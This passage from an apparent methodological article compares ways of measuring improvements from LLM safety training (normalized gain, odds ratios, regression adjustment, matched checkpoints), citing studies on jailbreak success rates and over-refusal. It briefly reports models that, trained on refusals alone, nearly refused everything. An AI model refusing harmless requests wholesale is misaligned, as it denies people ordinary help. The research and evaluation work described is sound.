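| Yi-1.5-9B | 73.9% | 10.3% | 2.6% | 0.75 |

Staged-Competence had the lower failure rate on every test for every model. Neither method made the models refuse more than 2% of harmless prompts, so general caution doesn't explain the gains.

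The design shows clearly which method was better, but not which model benefited most from the new one. That again depends on the measure, because the baseline, here the failure rate after standard DPO, ranged from 10% to 38%. Qwen benefited most in percentage points, as its failure rate fell by 25 points more with Staged-Competence than with standard DPO, compared with about 8 points more for each of the other two models. By normalized gain (g), Yi benefited most.

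Kumar and colleagues repeated the comparison on the original models, which still had their developers' safety training. These four results show how little room for improvement remained. The counts are inferred from the percentages, which fit tests of 450, 520 and 300 prompts.

| Model and test | Standard DPO | Staged-Competence | Failures | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, SORRY-Bench | 6.7% | 3.8% | 30 to 17 | 0.43 |
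| Qwen3-8B, SORRY-Bench | 5.3% | 4.9% | 24 to 22 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1 to 0 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-8B, HEx-PHI | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0 to 0 | undefined |

The largest g in the table comes from a single response. Even Llama's 0.43 has a 95% interval of about −0.01 to 0.68. g is defined for seven of the nine combinations of model and test, and those seven values average 0.69. Four of them are exactly 1.00, but together they cover only five repaired responses. Pooling all the prompts gives 82 failures with standard DPO and 54 with Staged-Competence, for a g of 0.34 with an interval of about 0.07 to 0.53.

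The repeat suggests that Staged-Competence also helps models with existing safety training, but it only roughly shows how much. Each result comes from one training run, and runs can differ widely. In the main experiment, Qwen trained with standard DPO failed 45.9% of AdvBench on average, with a standard deviation of 10.3 points between runs.

The grader adds uncertainty too. Kumar and colleagues compared its labels with human labels on 200 responses from the main experiment. Of the 100 it had labeled safe, people judged 13 unsafe. If the grader missed failures at a similar rate on the original models, their true failure rates could be well above the reported rate of about 5%.

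### What a low baseline loses

A model whose safety training has been removed may not behave like one that never had any. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, needed models without safety training to measure how much such training reduces helpfulness. The ideal comparison would be a model trained in the same way but without any safety data, but developers don't release such models. A raw pretrained model is a poor substitute because it often can't hold a coherent conversation. Yoon and colleagues therefore used released models with the safety training removed, and acknowledged that removing it might slightly affect other abilities. On ordinary tasks in several languages, these modified models scored up to 4.8 points lower than the originals, though a few scored slightly higher.

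Removing the safety training didn't equalize the baselines either. On English jailbreak prompts, the altered models' rates of unsafe responses ranged from 30% for Llama-3.3-70B to 84% for Gemma-3-27B. Some of the original training may also survive the removal, in which case new training might partly restore old behavior instead of teaching it from scratch.

The results may also be weak evidence about strong models. When a model fails on 90% of harmful prompts, most of its failures are probably easy to fix. A method that fixes them quickly could still fix none of C's last 16.

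### Training matched checkpoints

Matched checkpoints are saved versions of a model that had the same training except for the one thing under study. Yoon and colleagues made a matched pair from Qwen3-8B-Base, a pretrained model without instruction or safety training. They trained both versions on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions, mixed with 20,000 additional ordinary instructions for one version and 20,000 English safety examples for the other. Any systematic difference between the versions therefore comes from which 20,000 examples they got.

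The study gave harmless prompts that sound dangerous to two versions of the model, one trained with safety data and one without, and had another model choose the more helpful answer. It measured the helpfulness lost to safety training by how often the version without safety data won, so 50% means no difference. That version won 57.9% of the time in English, where safety training made the answers less helpful, and an average of 41.6% of the time in four other languages, where the judge tended to prefer the safety-trained version.

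The same measurement on the released Qwen3-32B and its altered version gave 57.4% in English and an average of 47.9% in the other languages. The results differed most in Chinese, with 41.5% for the matched pair and 55.6% for the released model. Yoon and colleagues attribute this difference to extra Chinese safety training by Qwen's developer. Matched checkpoints isolate the effect of the researchers' recipe, which may differ from a developer's. The design is also expensive, so they could use it for only one small model family.

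For A and C, the equivalent would be to run both trainings on copies of both models. The measures of gain gave predictions from 41% to 85% for A's refusal rate after C's training, and the experiment would show which was closest. A result near 85% would favor normalized gain, and one near 73% would favor the odds ratio. If A's training worked better on A and C's worked better on C, neither training would be better in general.

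Matching models by baseline doesn't fix a saturated test, which can hide differences between them. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, gave the same safety training to two closely related small models. The developers of one, SafeLM, had rewritten harmful text in its pretraining data, while the other, SmolLM2, had ordinary pretraining. Attacks succeeded on 0.16% of prompts for SafeLM and 2.58% for SmolLM2, averaged over four tests. After further training on math problems, the rates rose to 0.80% and 14.16%, widening the gap from about 2 percentage points to about 13.

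Shang and colleagues also trained SmolLM2 to imitate SafeLM in two ways. In one, SafeLM corrected SmolLM2's own responses, and in the other, SmolLM2 learned from SafeLM's responses. The two versions had similar attack success rates at first, 0.16% and 0.31%, but after the math training the rates rose to 5.16% and 15.47%.

### Counting the training needed to reach a target

Researchers can also fix the final pass rate and compare how much training each method needs to reach it. The result is a number of examples or training steps, so it doesn't depend on the choice between raw gain, g and the odds ratio.

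Kumar and colleagues used the score of standard DPO trained on all the data as the target, and gave Staged-Competence half or three quarters of the data. The scores are average failure rates on the same three tests, from one run each.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO, all the data | 23.6% | 32.9% |
| Staged-Competence, 50% of the data | 12.3% | 46.0% |
| Staged-Competence, 75% of the data | 10.3% | 16.1% |
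| Staged-Competence, all the data | 11.4% | 4.0% |

Staged-Competence matched standard DPO with at most half the data on Llama, and with between half and three quarters of it on Qwen. Testing more amounts of data would narrow these ranges. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the Qwen experiment with a data set about four times as large, half the data was enough, and Staged-Competence had a failure rate of 24.4%, compared with 58.5% for standard DPO.

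Comparing how much training models need to reach a fixed target still favors the model that starts closer to it. Raising the refusal rate from 40% to 90% should take more training than raising it from 80% to 90%, whichever method is better. Evaluators can reduce this problem by testing each model at intervals during training and comparing only the range of refusal rates that both models pass through. If model A needs 2,000 examples to get from 80% to 90% and model B needs 1,500, B learned faster over that range. Even then, the prompts that A still fails when its refusal rate is 80% may be easier or harder than the ones B still fails at that rate.

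The target also needs a limit on over-refusal, because a model can reach any pass rate quickly by learning to refuse everything. Zbib and colleagues' models nearly refused everything after training on refusals alone.

### Adjusting for the baseline statistically

If the training is already over, evaluators can adjust the final scores instead. They fit a regression equation to results from many models:

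final score = a + b × baseline + effect of the method

The slope, b, is the number of points a model's expected final score rises for each extra point of baseline. The effect of the method is the difference in expected final score between models with the same baseline but different training. Comparing raw gains amounts to setting b to 1, because a raw gain subtracts the full baseline from the final score. The regression instead estimates b from the data, and the estimate is often below 1.

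The two analyses can contradict each other, as the statistician Frederic Lord pointed out in 1967. In his example, a university wants to know whether its dining hall food affects men and women differently, so it weighs students in September and June. *Lord's Paradox and two network meta-analysis models* (Tu and Hodges, 2025) simulated weights for 100 women and 100 men.

| Group | Average weight before | Average weight after | Change |
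|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 56.20 kg | 55.75 kg | −0.46 kg |
| Men | 70.90 kg | 70.08 kg | −0.83 kg |

Two statisticians do their arithmetic correctly but reach different conclusions. One compares the weight changes, finds a difference of only 0.37 kg, and concludes that the food affected both sexes alike. The other runs the regression and gets a slope of 0.77. Men finish 3.02 kg heavier than women with the same starting weight, so the second concludes that men gained about 3 kg more.

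The conflict arises because the slope is below 1 and the groups started far apart. If a woman and a man both weigh 63.5 kg in September, she is heavy for a woman and he is light for a man, so by regression to the mean each tends to move toward the average of their own group. The equation predicts about 61.4 kg for her and 64.4 kg for him. The second statistician's 3 kg is this difference, although neither group gained weight on average.

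The paradox also occurs with yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a model passes a prompt. In *Correcting for a Baseline Difference in Group Comparisons on a Binary Outcome*, Van Breukelen (2026) constructed two groups of 1,000 people with different baselines whose log-odds changed by the same amount. Comparing the changes indicated no treatment effect, while adjusting for the baseline indicated that the treatment had doubled the odds.

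Van Breukelen found the same conflict in a Dutch study that sent schoolchildren letters to discourage smoking. Over the first five months, the letters appeared to work when he adjusted for the baseline (p = 0.03) but not when he compared changes (p = 0.99). The baseline-adjusted result was no longer significant once he accounted for pupils being grouped in schools.

### Which analysis to trust

The right analysis depends on how the groups came to differ. Van Breukelen recommends adjusting for the baseline if researchers assigned the treatment at random or based on baseline scores. A developer that used a new method on its lowest-scoring models should therefore adjust, because regression to the mean would make those models' raw gains look too large.

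If the groups already existed, as with models from two companies, neither comparing changes nor adjusting for the baseline is reliable. Comparing changes assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the treatment, while adjusting for the baseline assumes in effect that any initial difference between the groups is accidental.

Statisticians have disagreed about such cases for decades. *Lord's 'paradox' explained* (2023) reports that Lord later favored comparing changes, while others usually prefer to adjust for the baseline. *Analyses of 'change scores' do not estimate causal effects in observational data* argues that comparing changes gives no meaningful causal estimate unless researchers assigned the treatment at random.

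For A, B and C, the slope determines the ranking. Subtracting b times the baseline from each final score gives these adjusted scores:

| Slope b | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (raw gain) | 30 | 10 | 3 | A |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 51 | C, barely |
| 0 (final score) | 70 | 90 | 99 | C |

The results from the three models can't determine the slope b. Each model had its own training, so the equation has four unknowns (a, b and two differences between trainings) but only three results, and any slope fits them perfectly. Evaluators can estimate b by assuming that all three trainings were equally good, which gives 0.51, but whether they were is the question the evaluators set out to study.

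A few more models would help only a little. Suppose five models receive one method and five receive another, and their final scores typically vary by 5 points around the regression line. Even if both groups have the same average baseline, the 95% interval for the difference between the methods is about 7.5 points either way, which is more than C's 4 points of headroom. The interval is wider if the groups have different baselines or some of the models are closely related.

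### A model with effects for prompts

Evaluators can use more of the data by fitting a Rasch model with an added effect of training to the individual responses. They usually treat the prompts' difficulties as draws from a normal distribution, which makes the model a generalized linear mixed model. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommend such models for AI benchmarks, partly because the models also estimate how difficult each prompt is. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses one with an effect for each prompt and reports the results as odds ratios with 95% intervals.

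Giving each prompt its own effect in the model fixes a weakness of the ordinary odds ratio. In an earlier example, training multiplied the odds of passing by 9 on every prompt, but the odds ratio for the whole test was only 2.9 because the test mixed easy and difficult prompts. On 2,000 such prompts, training would repair about 549 and break about 61, a ratio of 9. Van Breukelen showed that when each prompt has one result before training and one after, the ratio of repaired to broken prompts matches the odds ratio in this kind of model. If C's training repaired 16 prompts and broke 4, its odds ratio is 4. If it repaired 12 and broke none, the ratio has no finite value.

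The equation still assumes that training shifts every prompt's log-odds by the same amount. Collecting more responses also doesn't make up for having too few models. Testing models A, B and C on 400 prompts before and after training gives 2,400 responses, which measure each model's own shift but cover only three training runs. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits a related statistical model to 29,923 results from 54 AI models on 1,117 tasks, which is a much better basis for estimating how models differ.

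### A report for A, B and C

A developer who can't rerun the training can still report the results so that readers can answer their own questions. The over-refusal figures below are invented and assume a test set of 400 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Figure | A | B | C | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures, of 400 harmful prompts | 240 to 120 | 80 to 40 | 16 to 4 | How much data is behind the other figures? |
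| Final pass rate | 70% | 90% | 99% | How safe is the model now? |
| Raw gain, in points | 30 (23 to 37) | 10 (5 to 15) | 3.0 (0.8 to 5.2) | How many more of every 100 such requests does it handle safely? |
| Normalized gain | 0.50 (0.41 to 0.58) | 0.50 (0.29 to 0.65) | 0.75 (0.26 to 0.92) | What share of its original failures has gone? |
| Harmless prompts refused | 2% to 15% | 3% to 4% | 5% to 5% | Did it also become more likely to refuse harmless requests? |

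The last row changes how to interpret A's large gain, which came with 13 more refusals per 100 harmless prompts and a lower d′. B's one-point rise could easily be chance.

The developer should also name the test and the grader, and state the number of responses per prompt, the system prompt, and how often the grader flags safe responses. For C, people should read all the flagged responses. The developer should also report how many prompts were repaired and how many were broken, because the failure counts don't show this.

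No row shows whether C's training is a better method than A's. The intervals for normalized gain overlap, and the two training runs worked on different failures. The developer could find out by running C's training on a copy of A and comparing the pass rate with A's 70%.
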